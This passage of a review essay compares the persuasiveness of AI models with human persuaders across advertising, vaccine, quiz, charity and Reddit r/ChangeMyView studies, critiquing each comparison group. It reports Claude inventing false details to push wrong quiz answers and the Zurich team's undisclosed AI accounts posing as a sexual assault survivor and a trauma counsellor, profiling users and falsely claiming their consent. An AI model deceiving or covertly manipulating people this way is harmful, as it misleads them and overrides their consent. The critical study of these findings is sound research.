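Research on commercial advertising also uses the word "expert" loosely. Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Generated Ads*, reported that GPT-3.5 matched human experts at writing one-line phone advertisements, winning 51.1% of choices. The human advertisements came from an earlier academic experiment on targeting people by personality, so the result does not show that GPT-3.5 matches a working copywriter. In a second experiment, 59.1% of 800 people preferred the AI's advertisements, which combined text and images. One of the researchers had chosen each of these from the output of three language models. The researchers call the result a conservative lower bound because the person choosing had no advertising training, but choosing among several candidates still helps the AI. Each participant also compared just two advertisements,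 one human and one AI, and preferring an advertisement is different from being persuaded to buy a phone.

Political advertisements are a more realistic comparison because campaigns have paid for them. The first experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* used an even stronger one, a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants. The researchers chose the video because it had persuaded people well in earlier research. The consultants' messages had no such testing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the video, moving views by 0.36 points on a five-point scale compared with the video's 0.35, and the two were still level five weeks later.

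In the second experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ordinary campaign advertisements won over about the same share of people, but the advertisements had a small, statistically significant lead of 0.06 points on the full five-point scale. In the first *Benchmarking* experiment, run in August 2025, newer models clearly beat advertisements on immigration, where chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points and an advertisement raised it by 13.5.

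The chatbots' lead on the minimum wage is less certain. Because of a technical fault, participants saw a blank page instead of the human advertisement, so the researchers used the advertisement's effect from the earlier study. They adjusted that figure from 9.7 to 5.9 percentage points to account for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so they led either way, but the adjustment nearly doubled their lead, from 3.9 points to 7.7.

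All these tests compared a short video with a live text conversation. The typical chatbot in the 2025 immigration and minimum-wage tests wrote 614 words and could answer objections, while a one-minute advertisement fits perhaps 150 spoken words and is the same for everyone. A campaign may not mind this mismatch if it is choosing between the two and wants to know which works. But the mismatch makes the result poor evidence that AI is better than people at persuading, because a person in the same chat might also have beaten the advertisement.

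Advertisements are also designed to reach people who did not ask for them, but the experiments removed that advantage by paying everyone to take part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks* tried to account for this by including the cost of getting voters to pay attention. It estimated $48 to $74 per persuaded voter for chatbots and $100 for traditional campaigning, but found traditional methods much easier to scale.

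A vaccine trial came closer to matching the time spent with each kind of message. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, recruited 1,297 parents whose children had not had the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine or who were unsure whether their children had. For at least three minutes, some parents chatted with GPT-4o and others read pages of about 600 words from their country's health agency. Sehgal said in Penn Engineering's *Testing AI Against Public Health's Existing Tools* that it would have been easy to get a positive result by comparing the chatbot with nothing or with something very weak.

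The official pages raised parents' intention to vaccinate by 0.53 standard deviations compared with no message. The chatbot raised it by 0.48 in its usual style and by 0.33 when it wrote short, conversational replies. The chatbot did not outperform the pages even though the researchers had told it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating, while every parent in a country saw the same pages. After 45 days, only the pages still had a measurable effect on intentions, and neither approach had increased reported vaccinations. More parents dropped out of the chatbot groups, which adds some uncertainty, although the researchers adjusted statistically for missing answers.

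The American parents read material from the CDC, whose short posts had done worse than GPT-3's messages in the earlier vaccine study. The two studies show that naming a respected publisher is not enough to define a human comparison group, because the same agency's social media posts and full web pages can be very different comparison texts. They do not show that longer official text is more persuasive, since they also differed in the vaccine, the audience and the AI model.

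## People paid by results: a quiz contest and charity appeals

Crowdworkers on a flat fee have little reason to revise what they write, and some of the AI's lead may come from that lack of effort. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, for example, GPT-4, when given demographic facts about its opponents, was more persuasive than the human debater in 64.4% of the pairs where the two were not equally persuasive. That figure is a poor measure of human ability unless the human debaters wanted to win.

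One remedy is to pay persuaders for success. Before 2025, Bai and colleagues and Anthropic had each promised a prize to their most persuasive writer. But Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues objected in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) that many experimenters paid nothing for success, or as little as $0.50 each time. They set up a live contest in which about one human persuader in seven would win a bonus. Their 2026 revision, retitled *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, adds a second AI model.

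### Ten questions and a hidden instruction

On 10 February 2025, the team ran the experiment with 1,242 Americans from Prolific. Software randomly assigned 354 of them to be persuaders and the rest to be quiz takers. A fifth of the quiz takers worked alone as a control group, and the others chatted with either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers. Some were ordinary trivia, and some paired a real answer with an invented one, such as whether Edvard Munch painted *The Scream* or "The Ballet of the Swan". Others asked for forecasts, such as whether petrol in California would be cheaper in two weeks. For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Persuaders saw the right answer or, for forecasts, the recent trend. They had two to three minutes per question and had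 to send at least two messages.

Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not help. The most accurate also won £10 bonuses, so quiz takers had a financial reason to resist bad advice. The people being persuaded in most attitude experiments have no such incentive.

Each persuader earned £5 for a session of about half an hour, and the 50 most successful earned another £10. Success meant compliance, the share of questions on which the quiz taker chose the answer the persuader was pushing.

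| Persuader's task | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid humans | Claude's lead in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% | 7.6 (4.7 to 10.6) |
| Push the right answer | 88.6% | 85.1% | 3.5 (0.8 to 6.1) |
| Push the wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% | 10.3 (5.9 to 14.8) |

These percentages include people who would have picked the answer the persuader argued for anyway. Because the direction was random, a persuader who had no effect would still have scored about 50% overall. The human persuaders therefore added about 10 points and Claude about 17.5, so Claude was roughly 1.8 times as persuasive.

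Comparing the results with the control group gives a similar ratio. People in that group, who worked alone, got 70.2% of their answers right. Honest advice raised this to 78.0% if it came from a person and 82.4% if it came from Claude. Dishonest advice lowered it to 62.4% if it came from a person and 55.1% if it came from Claude.

Claude's lead was less robust when it argued for right answers. On 12 questions, more than 90% of the control group had answered correctly, which left almost no room for persuasion. When the researchers removed those questions, Claude's lead on right answers fell to 2.7 points and was no longer significant, while its lead on wrong answers stayed close to 10 points.

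The people may have lost to Claude because they disliked lying. Claude's instructions told it that lying was part of a game its partner had agreed to play. There is no obvious sign that discomfort held the human persuaders back, since they raised and lowered accuracy by the same amount, 7.8 points. But accuracy started at 70%, which left much more room to lower it than to raise it, so discomfort may still have limited how far they lowered it.

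### What a £10 prize can tell us

Every human persuader could win the bonus, so the experiment cannot show whether the money made people more persuasive, or by how much. It does show that Claude beat people who had been offered this prize. To measure the bonus's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign some persuaders to a flat fee and others to a bonus.

Performance pay can improve a group by making its members try harder, and by attracting better people while weaker ones leave. Commission does both for a sales team. In the quiz, pay could only increase effort, because the software assigned people to the persuader role after they had signed up. These persuaders were even less selected than the usual crowdworkers, who have at least accepted a persuasion task.

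It is also unclear how hard the prize made people try. Schoenegger and colleagues judged from participants' messages that they saw £10 as a significant bonus. The prize was twice the £5 fee, but with 50 prizes for 354 people, it averaged only £1.41 per persuader.

The reward for trying harder was smaller still. Consider an average persuader who, through extra effort, raises their expected compliance from 60% to 65%. The human scores had a standard deviation of about 19 points. If we treat that spread as luck and the scores as roughly normal, this persuader's chance of a prize rises from about 14% to 21%:

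value of the extra effort = £10 × (0.207 − 0.141) ≈ £0.65

For a weaker persuader who expects to score 50%, the same improvement is worth about 35p. So the prize gave people outside the top seventh only a small incentive to try, since they could still win it with luck. Many people will try anyway, out of pride or for fun, but then the prize isn't what motivates them.

The chats suggest that some persuaders did not try very hard. Humans wrote an average of 14 words per question, spread over about two messages, while Claude wrote 70. Typing speed and waiting for the other person explain some of the gap, but the chats lasted at least two minutes, and the debaters in the 2026 experiments wrote 54 words in a typical reply. In one published example, a human persuader's only argument for New Zealand was that it "sounds better", and when the quiz taker asked how confident they were, the persuader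 answered "very".

A larger bonus might have produced longer messages, but it wouldn't have given people more knowledge in two minutes. The rules banned web searches and AI tools, so a persuader who knew nothing about Munch had only the correct answer to work with. Claude could add that the painting shows a distorted face against an orange sky and had sold for about $120 million. When it was arguing for a wrong answer, it could invent equally specific details. In another published example, it told a quiz taker that Darwin had sailed on the *Endeavour*.

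The human persuaders would have needed to add about 17.5 points instead of 10 to match Claude. I would not rule out that well-paid, well-prepared people could do this in a quiz, but the experiment doesn't show whether they could.

### A second model and a shrinking lead

For the follow-up, the team recruited 559 more Americans. Of these, 374 chatted with DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, and 185 took the quiz alone. Questions about personal finance and conspiracy theories replaced the forecasts. The team recruited no new human persuaders, so it compared DeepSeek with the persuaders from February 2025, who had faced different quiz takers and partly different questions.

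The fairest comparison uses only the two kinds of question that all three faced:

| Persuader | All shared questions | Pushing the right answer | Pushing the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 94.0% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 62.6% | 91.9% | 34.7% |
| Paid humans | 59.3% | 89.8% | 28.2% |

DeepSeek's results fall between Claude's and the humans' in every column. In the researchers' analysis, it beat the humans at persuading people to give wrong answers but not right ones. If the researchers had tested only DeepSeek, they would have reported a more qualified result with the same human persuaders.

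Claude's measured lead also depended on the number of questions. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders and lost roughly one point with each further question, while the humans stayed level. By the tenth question its lead was about 4 points. A one-question experiment would have shown a much larger lead than the ten-question average of 7.6 points, and a longer quiz might have shown a smaller one.

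The decline came from the cases where Claude argued for wrong answers. Quiz takers kept following its good advice, but those who had resisted its bad advice became less likely to follow bad advice later. This did not happen with human persuaders. Recognizing Claude as an AI does not seem to explain the difference. About 91% of its partners did so, but half of the people with a human partner also thought they were talking to an AI, and they complied no less than the others. Schoenegger and colleagues tentatively suggest that style is the more likely cause, since Claude's chats contained more repeated phrasing and rhetorical habits.

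Style may also explain part of Claude's lead. Claude used more words such as "definitely" and "completely", while people hedged more, and its use of these words statistically accounted for some of its advantage. But this explanation doesn't seem to hold generally. In the 2026 political chats, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive.

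### Six charities and ten cents

The quiz had one human group. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) comes closer to testing how much the choice of people matters. It reports two experiments on donation appeals that used different human writers but the same appeals by OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

Each participant saw six posts on one page, styled like Twitter/X posts. The posts were at most 280 characters long and asked for donations to six real cancer research charities. GPT-4.5 had written three of them and people had written the other three, but participants did not know which were which. Within each set of three, one post was generic, one suited the participant's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and one suited a very different person.

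Participants then divided a $0.10 bonus between themselves and the charities, and the researchers passed on the donations. Participants also marked each post "like", "neutral" or "dislike" and rated its persuasiveness from 1 to 7.

In the first experiment, 16 graduate and postgraduate students with training in behavioural science wrote the human posts. To give people a better chance in the second, the researchers recruited 164 American crowdworkers, paid them $1 each and promised $10 to the writers of the ten posts that raised the most. The crowdworkers also had an easier task when writing personalized posts, because they only had to appeal to people like themselves.

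| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 16 trained students | 164 crowdworkers |
| Bonus for raising the most | None reported | $10 for each of the top ten |
| Posts per writer | About 19 | About 2 |
| Average length (GPT-4.5: 36 words) | 38.7 words | 30.0 words |
| Readers analysed | 658 | 642 |
| Share of the $0.10 given to each GPT-4.5 post | 14.2% | 13.3% |
| Share given to each human post | 12.7% | 10.5% |
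| GPT-4.5's lead | 1.5 points | 2.8 points |
| Persuasiveness, GPT-4.5 and human | 5.09 and 4.84 | 4.81 and 4.46 |
| Likes, from −1 to 1, GPT-4.5 and human | 0.64 and 0.54 | 0.60 and 0.39 |

GPT-4.5 outperformed the human writers on every measure in both experiments, so changing the writers did not change the overall result. Its lead in donations was significant both times, but the amounts were tiny. Its three posts together raised about 0.45 cents more per reader than the three human posts in the first experiment and about 0.84 cents more in the second. Each GPT-4.5 post raised 12% more than a human post in the first experiment and 27% more in the second.

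Those percentages don't measure how much more a charity would raise by switching to AI, because all six posts competed for the same ten cents. The experiment also lacked a group that saw only human posts and a group that saw no posts. If all six charities had used GPT-4.5, readers might have given the same total and divided it differently.

### Did the paid writers do worse?

The humans did worse against GPT-4.5 in the second experiment, despite the prize. Caffier and colleagues suggest that the students may have been better writers, and that this outweighed the laypeople's stronger motivation and familiarity with their audience. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it.

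The change in GPT-4.5's lead between the two experiments could be due to chance. Among readers who gave anything, its posts received 5.3 points more of the donated money than the human posts in the first experiment (95% interval 0.9 to 9.7) and 10.6 points more in the second (4.5 to 16.7). If the two samples are independent, the leads differ by 5.3 points, with an interval from about −2 to 13. The crowdworkers could therefore have done much worse than the students, or slightly better.

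The readers changed as well. In the first experiment 90% of them gave something, compared with 77% in the second. GPT-4.5's posts were reused unchanged and still raised less, so the writers can't explain all of the drop in the human score. The human score did fall more than GPT-4.5's, but that might be because less generous readers are also choosier.

We also can't separate the effect of the prize from the other differences, because the second group had less training, a narrower brief and far fewer posts to write. Crowdworkers without the prize might have done even worse, in which case the prize helped but not enough to make up for the lack of training. To find out, the researchers would have needed to offer the prize to half the students and half the crowdworkers.

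The narrower brief, which had people write for their own demographic group, may not have helped much. Caffier and colleagues credit it for the fact that personalized posts raised more than generic ones in the second experiment but not in the first. But GPT-4.5's personalized posts were the same in both experiments, and the benefit of personalization did not differ significantly between its posts and the human ones. The change in readers, or chance, could explain the result at least as well.

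GPT-4.5's posts were slightly shorter than those of the students it beat, so it did not win that contest by writing more. The crowdworkers averaged 30 words, while the students averaged nearly 39 under the same 280-character limit. Perhaps the crowdworkers thought that short appeals work better, or perhaps a small chance of winning $10 didn't motivate them to write more.

That chance was small and depended heavily on luck. At most ten of the 164 writers could win. The 642 readers each saw three of the 327 human posts, so a post had about six readers on average. With so few people dividing ten cents each, the top ten posts were probably not the ten best. The quiz had a similar weakness, because each human persuader's score came from a single quiz taker. Researchers who want a prize to reward skill need to score each persuader on many more people.

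Neither group of writers raised money for a living. Caffier and colleagues defend the choice by noting that volunteers, researchers and office staff write many charities' social media posts. The comparison is sensible for a small charity that relies on such people, but a large charity that hires a fundraising agency would need a different test.

### From incentivized persuaders to the bottom rung

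The quiz study's title describes its human group as "incentivized", which is accurate in comparison with people on a flat fee. A year later, Hackenburg and colleagues borrowed the pay rule for the least favoured of the five human groups in their 2026 experiments. They offered £10 to the top 10% of their 132 randomly chosen crowdworkers and described this as matching the quiz protocol. The prize was the same size, but the quiz had rewarded about the top 14%.

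The other four groups competed for a top prize of £1,000, and three of them also earned a bonus for each conversation, based on how they compared with the AI. The bonus averaged £8 to £10 per conversation, about as much as the quiz's entire prize. It was also better than a prize for the top few at rewarding people who had no realistic hope of finishing first.

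## Online debaters: percentile scores from Reddit's r/ChangeMyView

Unlike the paid participants in the quiz and charity experiments, members of the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView argue without pay, some of them for years. OpenAI and a team at the University of Zurich both used members' comments as the human side of a persuasion test. Both reported the AI's score as a percentile, but the two percentiles measure different things. OpenAI dropped its test in early 2025, and that spring, after a public outcry, the Zurich team decided not to publish its study.

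### How the forum works

A member, called the original poster, states an opinion with reasons and invites others to argue. If a comment changes the poster's view, even slightly, the poster gives it a delta (Δ). *Can AI Change Your View?*, the Zurich team's extended abstract, reproduces a discussion in which the poster wanted higher pay for teachers of hard-to-staff subjects. The poster gave a delta to a comment that suggested raising pay for all teachers instead.

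One advantage of deltas over strangers' ratings is that they come from the person whose view is being challenged. But a delta doesn't measure how far the view moved, and there is no control group to show how many posters would have softened their views anyway.

Most comments earn no delta, partly because so many people reply. *ARGUS* (2026), a study of storytelling in arguments, counts about 50 comments per post in the forum's discussions from 2013 to 2015. If 20 people reply directly to a post and the poster awards one delta, their success rate is only 5%. A low delta rate is therefore normal and doesn't show that members argue badly.

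These debaters should have some advantages over crowdworkers. They choose which posts to answer, they can practise as much as they like, and the person they are arguing with has asked to be challenged. But they may put very little effort into any one comment, since nothing depends on it.

Researchers also need to know that people wrote the comments they use for the human comparison. *I understand your perspective* (2026), a study of how language models persuade, uses a public collection of 20,626 posts and about 1.26 million comments from the forum. All of them date from before 2016, so no language model wrote them. The Zurich team, however, ranked its AI against comments from roughly November 2023 to November 2024, when chatbots were already popular, so AI may have written some of them.

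### OpenAI's percentile compares texts

OpenAI (2024) described its ChangeMyView test in the *o1 System Card*, the safety report for its o1 model, and OpenAI (2025) repeated the test in the *o3-mini System Card*. The company collected old forum posts and human replies to them, and had its models reply to the same posts. Human raters saw a post with either a human or an AI reply and graded how persuasive the reply was from 1 to 5. OpenAI collected 3,000 of these ratings.

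OpenAI placed GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini in the "80–90th percentile" of humans and reserved "clear superhuman performance" for scores above the 95th. The Ars Technica article *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users* also gave earlier scores, the 38th percentile for GPT-3.5 and the 77th for o1-mini.

OpenAI defined its percentile as the probability that raters score a random AI reply above a random human one. The figure compares single replies and does not rank the AI among Reddit users, so the headline is a misreading.

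The difference is easiest to see with normal distributions. Suppose that the scores of AI texts and human texts are both normally distributed with the same standard deviation, and that the AI's average is *d* standard deviations higher. Then:

win probability = Φ(*d* / √2)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The √2 appears because both texts vary, which makes the gap between them more variable than either text alone. Reversing the formula shows how large a lead each score implies:

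| Win probability | AI's average lead (standard deviations) | Share of human texts below the average AI text |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | −0.43 | 33% |
| 77% | 1.04 | 85% |
| 82% | 1.29 | 90% |
| 90% | 1.81 | 96% |
| 95% | 2.33 | 99% |

A win probability of 82% therefore puts the average AI text at about the 90th percentile of human texts. To reach OpenAI's "superhuman" threshold, the average AI text would have to beat 99% of human texts, a higher bar than "95th percentile" suggests.

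Ranking people would give yet another result, because the same person writes good and bad comments. If all members were equally persuasive on average and only their individual comments varied, an AI with an 82% win probability would be more persuasive on average than every member. If differences between writers instead accounted for a quarter of the variance in text scores, the standard deviation of writers' averages would be half that of texts. A lead of 1.29 text standard deviations would then equal about 2.6 writer standard deviations, putting the AI above more than 99% of writers.

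So the headline may have understated how the AI ranked among Reddit users. OpenAI also concluded from its persuasion tests that o3-mini "does not outperform top human writers". The ChangeMyView test gives little support for that conclusion, because OpenAI compared texts and did not measure how persuasive any individual writer was.

### Ties, raters and "persuasive" humans

Another problem is that two texts can get the same grade on OpenAI's five-point scale. The definition counts only AI texts rated *more* persuasive, which suggests that ties count against the AI. If OpenAI compared single grades this way, an AI whose grades were distributed exactly like the human ones would score at most 40%, because at least a fifth of the pairs would tie and the AI would win only half of the rest. GPT-3.5's score of 38% would then be close to parity, although Ars Technica described that model as significantly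 less persuasive than random humans.

The same rule might have made the superhuman threshold unreachable. Suppose raters gave 6% of the human replies a 5. An AI that got a 5 every time would tie with those replies and reach only the 94th percentile. OpenAI could have avoided this by counting ties as half a win or by averaging several raters' grades for each text, but neither system card explains how OpenAI handled ties.

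A win also doesn't measure the size of a reply's persuasive effect. An AI reply graded 2 beats a human reply graded 1, even if neither would change anyone's mind. The raters were third parties judging how persuasive a reply seemed, rather than people whose views the reply was meant to change. This put the human replies at a particular disadvantage, because people wrote them for one poster, whose objections and tone they may have picked up on in ways that a rater wouldn't notice.

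OpenAI also doesn't make clear how good the human replies were. It first calls them "existing persuasive human responses" and later refers to "a randomly selected human response". A score of 80% to 90% is impressive if the AI was compared only with replies that had earned deltas, a small, successful minority of comments, but much easier to reach if the human replies were drawn from all those posted.

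The models may also have benefited from their training data. The posts were old and public, so the data might have included some of them, along with the replies that won deltas.

### A safety threshold that OpenAI dropped

The choice of human comparison group also mattered because OpenAI used its persuasion tests to help set risk levels under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI rated o3-mini a "medium" risk for persuasion. Under the framework, it could not have released the model if the rating had still been "high" after safety measures.

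OpenAI's February 2025 system card for GPT-4.5 no longer included the ChangeMyView test. It had only two persuasion tests, both games between AI models. In one, a model tries to persuade GPT-4o to give it money, and in the other it tries to trick GPT-4o into saying a codeword. OpenAI was reconsidering its approach because real-world persuasion also depends on how people personalize, distribute and repeat a message. This is a reasonable objection to scoring single replies, but the remaining tests involved no humans, either as persuaders or as the people being persuaded.

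In April, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and the company decided that persuasion didn't fit. OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to deal with the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a research institute, suggested in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a broader societal and regulatory issue.

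OpenAI later listed "harmful manipulation" as a risk again in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements. But it called its approach exploratory and preferred post-release monitoring to pre-release testing. It set no new threshold based on human persuaders.

### The Zurich experiment

The Zurich team tested AI on the live forum. Between November 2024 and March 2025, its semi-automated accounts commented on 1,061 posts without telling anyone that an AI had written the comments. The team randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions:

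- **Generic:** the AI saw only the post.
- **Personalization:** the AI also saw the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments.
- **Community aligned:** a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote the generic and personalized replies. The team excluded posts that later disappeared, leaving 478 observations.

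| Who wrote the comment | Share earning a delta (95% interval) | Percentile among all users | Percentile among "experts" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, generic | 16.8% (12 to 23) | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| AI, personalization | 18.0% (13 to 25) | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| AI, community aligned | 9.0% (5 to 14) | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Humans | 2.7% (2 to 3) | – | – |

The generic and personalized replies did about equally well, so profiling the posters did not clearly help. Training a model on the forum's successful comments gave the worst AI result, perhaps because the model also picked up habits unrelated to persuasion. That condition was also the only one that relied on GPT-4o alone.

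Unlike OpenAI's, the Zurich percentiles do rank the AI among people. The team calculated each user's delta rate and found where the AI's rate fell among them. The two kinds of percentile can differ enormously even on the same data. Pick one generic AI comment and one human comment at random, and treat their chances of a delta as independent:

- The AI alone earns a delta: 0.168 × 0.973 ≈ 16%
- The human alone earns a delta: 0.027 × 0.832 ≈ 2%
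- Both or neither earn one: about 81%

The AI's win probability is 57% if we count ties as half a win and 88% if we ignore them. The second figure is within OpenAI's "80–90th percentile", yet the same AI delta rate ranked at the 98.7th percentile of users. Much of the difference between the Zurich percentiles and OpenAI's could therefore come from how they were calculated, rather than from AI improving or the live forum suiting it better.

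The team counted only direct replies to the post, which the forum requires to challenge the poster's view. It credited each reply with any delta that appeared in the discussion beneath it, which was generous to the human debaters because a person could get credit for a better point that someone else made further down.

The missing posts are a bigger worry, because more than half of the posts dropped out. If people who had been persuaded tended to keep their posts while others deleted theirs, the remaining posts would overstate the AI's success. But even if every missing post had produced no delta, and the missing posts were spread evenly across the conditions, the generic rate would still be about 7.6%, nearly three times the human rate. Missing posts alone are therefore unlikely to explain the AI's lead.

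Replying quickly could also have helped the AI. It usually replied after about 15 minutes, when the poster was probably still reading, though the researchers report that the results held when they adjusted for this. They also excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, so the AI avoided some questions that human members still answered. On the other hand, people could choose posts on topics they cared or knew most about, while the AI had to answer the posts it was assigned.

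Posters on r/ChangeMyView have invited people to change their minds, although the team presented its study as a test of persuasion in the real world. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested a less favourable setting, in which a chatbot covertly argued against each user's position on universal basic income for eight weeks, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Views moved by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation. The experiment had no human persuader, so it can't show whether people would have done better. But it suggests that a high delta rate on r/ChangeMyView is poor evidence of how well AI would persuade people who haven't asked for an argument.

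### Who counted as a user and as an expert

"All users" meant people who had written at least 30 comments on the forum in the year before the experiment. This left out casual visitors, so the group was more practised than the forum's users as a whole.

"Experts" met the same condition and had earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The researchers chose experts on their earlier record and scored them on later comments, so the winner's curse did not inflate the scores.

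But 30 deltas can reflect persistence as much as skill. A member who earned deltas at the average rate of 2.7% would reach 30 after about 1,100 direct replies, while one who succeeded 10% of the time would need only 300, yet both count as experts. Selecting members by delta rate, with a minimum number of earlier comments, would have identified skilled persuaders more reliably but included fewer people with long experience.

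There may also have been very few experts. The team called them "a small subset" without giving a number. The smallest group that could produce all three percentiles has 57 people, of whom 43, 55 and 56 would have scored no higher than the three AI conditions, respectively. In that group, the "98th percentile among experts" would mean that one expert did better than the personalized AI. Larger groups also fit the percentiles. In a group of 114, for example, two experts would have done better.

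The researchers wrote that this result was close to thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI. A ranking among perhaps a few dozen volunteers on one forum is limited evidence for such a large claim. The AI's rate was also uncertain. The generic condition's interval starts at 12%, between the community-aligned rate of 9% and the generic estimate of 16.8%, so its rank among experts could be well below the 96th percentile, though not below the 75th.

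Luck also affects the human ranking. An average member who writes 30 comments has about a 44% chance of earning no deltas. A much better member, with a true rate of 10%, has about a 7% chance of scoring 20% or more, enough to appear to beat every AI condition. Some of the people ranked above the AI were probably lucky, which would make the AI's true rank slightly higher than reported. The researchers tried other cut-offs for both groups and found similar results.

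### Sixteen drafts for each AI comment

The AI's comments were selected before they were posted, while the human comments included everything that members had chosen to post, however hastily. For each post, the software wrote 16 replies, and a language model compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and the account posted the winner.

This means the experiment compared the AI draft that the judging model rated highest out of 16 with an ordinary human comment. People discard drafts too, but few would write 16 replies to a stranger and post only one. The selection took almost no effort, so it is fair to include it when asking what someone could achieve with these models, but less fair when asking whether the models write more persuasively than people.

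The Zurich team did not post any randomly chosen drafts, so nobody knows how much the selection helped. With a perfect judge and normally distributed quality, the best of 16 drafts would be about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, but real judges are far from perfect. Anthropic had found that its models' persuasiveness scores did not correlate well with human ones. Hackenburg and colleagues did find a benefit from choosing among at least 12 replies at each turn, so the Zurich team's tournament probably helped somewhat.

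Giving people the same advantage could change the result. If each of 16 human comments has an independent 2.7% chance of a delta, the chance that at least one earns a delta is:

1 − 0.973¹⁶ ≈ 35%

A judge who could always identify the successful comment would therefore give the human side a rate about twice the AI's. No real judge could do this, and some posters are more generous than others, so the true maximum is probably lower. But the calculation shows that the gap between 2.7% and 17% depends heavily on who gets to choose among drafts.

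A fairer test would use the same judging model to select both human and AI replies. Researchers could take 16 human replies to one post, have the model pick the best one, and count how often that reply had earned a delta. Archived discussions would be enough for the human side, though some threads would have fewer than 16 replies. Testing the AI replies would still require live posters, and this time researchers would need their consent.

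### Invented identities and a withdrawn study

The AI also invented personal histories, which gave it an advantage over honest people. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, its accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Human members can invent a past too, but most presumably draw on their own. Some of the AI's lead may therefore come from false identities, but the Zurich team did not report separate delta rates for comments that relied on them.

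*How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of 1,532 of the released comments, lists three main ethical objections: the secret use of automated accounts, these fabricated identities, and the profiling of people who had not consented. The AI's instructions, quoted in The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. The researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rules but argued that the importance of the subject justified it.

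The university's ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but its decisions were not legally binding, a spokesperson said in 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study, though the lead researcher received a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and issued legal demands. The researchers then decided not to publish their results. A university spokesperson said in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that the ethics committee planned a stricter review process. The extended abstract remains the main account of the delta rates, but it omits some details, including the number of "experts".

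## The best of many laypeople: a tournament of 1,154 persuaders

The Zurich team identified its "experts" by counting deltas, a measure that rises with persistence as well as skill. In 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues held a tournament to find skilled persuaders among ordinary people. The winners shifted views by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 for randomly chosen crowdworkers and about 12.9 for the AI. Whether a bigger search could find someone to match the AI depends on how much people differ in persuasiveness and how accurately a tournament can measure it.

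### Ten policies and a live chat

The study was released in June 2026 and revised in November. It reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 persuadees and 18,978 conversations. The first three shared a design and measured political views, while the fourth measured donations.

The political experiments covered ten British policy proposals, including raising the state pension age, allowing more immigrants and banning social media for under-16s. Each proposal's wording included a drawback. For example, persuadees rated whether the UK should keep the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers and leaves the head of state unelected. The debaters who took part had voted for the proposals they expected to argue best. Every other human group argued for the same proposals, so some lay persuaders presumably had to defend policies they opposed.

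Each persuadee answered three questions about a proposal on scales from 0 to 100, and the researchers averaged the answers. Software then randomly assigned the persuadee to an AI persuader, a human persuader or the control group's neutral chat. Nobody told persuadees whether their partner was human. Each chat ran for 2 to 10 exchanges, and the persuadee could leave after the second. A typical chat had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. Afterward, the persuadee answered the three questions again.

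To keep AI-written text out of the human conversations, the software blocked copying and pasting and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for a reply. This also prevented people from pasting in arguments they had prepared, as a real campaigner might.

Six models served as the AI persuader over the series: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently the most persuasive. The AI's score in each experiment is an average across the models used, so it understates what the best of them could do.

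About 5% of the persuadees in the first experiment left before the final questions, and more of them had been talking to a human than to an AI. The AI still led when the researchers assumed the pattern of dropout least favourable to it. The scores measure how far people moved on the day, and the effects of both AI and human persuaders had shrunk substantially by a follow-up survey in September 2026, a median of ten months after the chats in the first two experiments.

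### Four rounds and a fresh test

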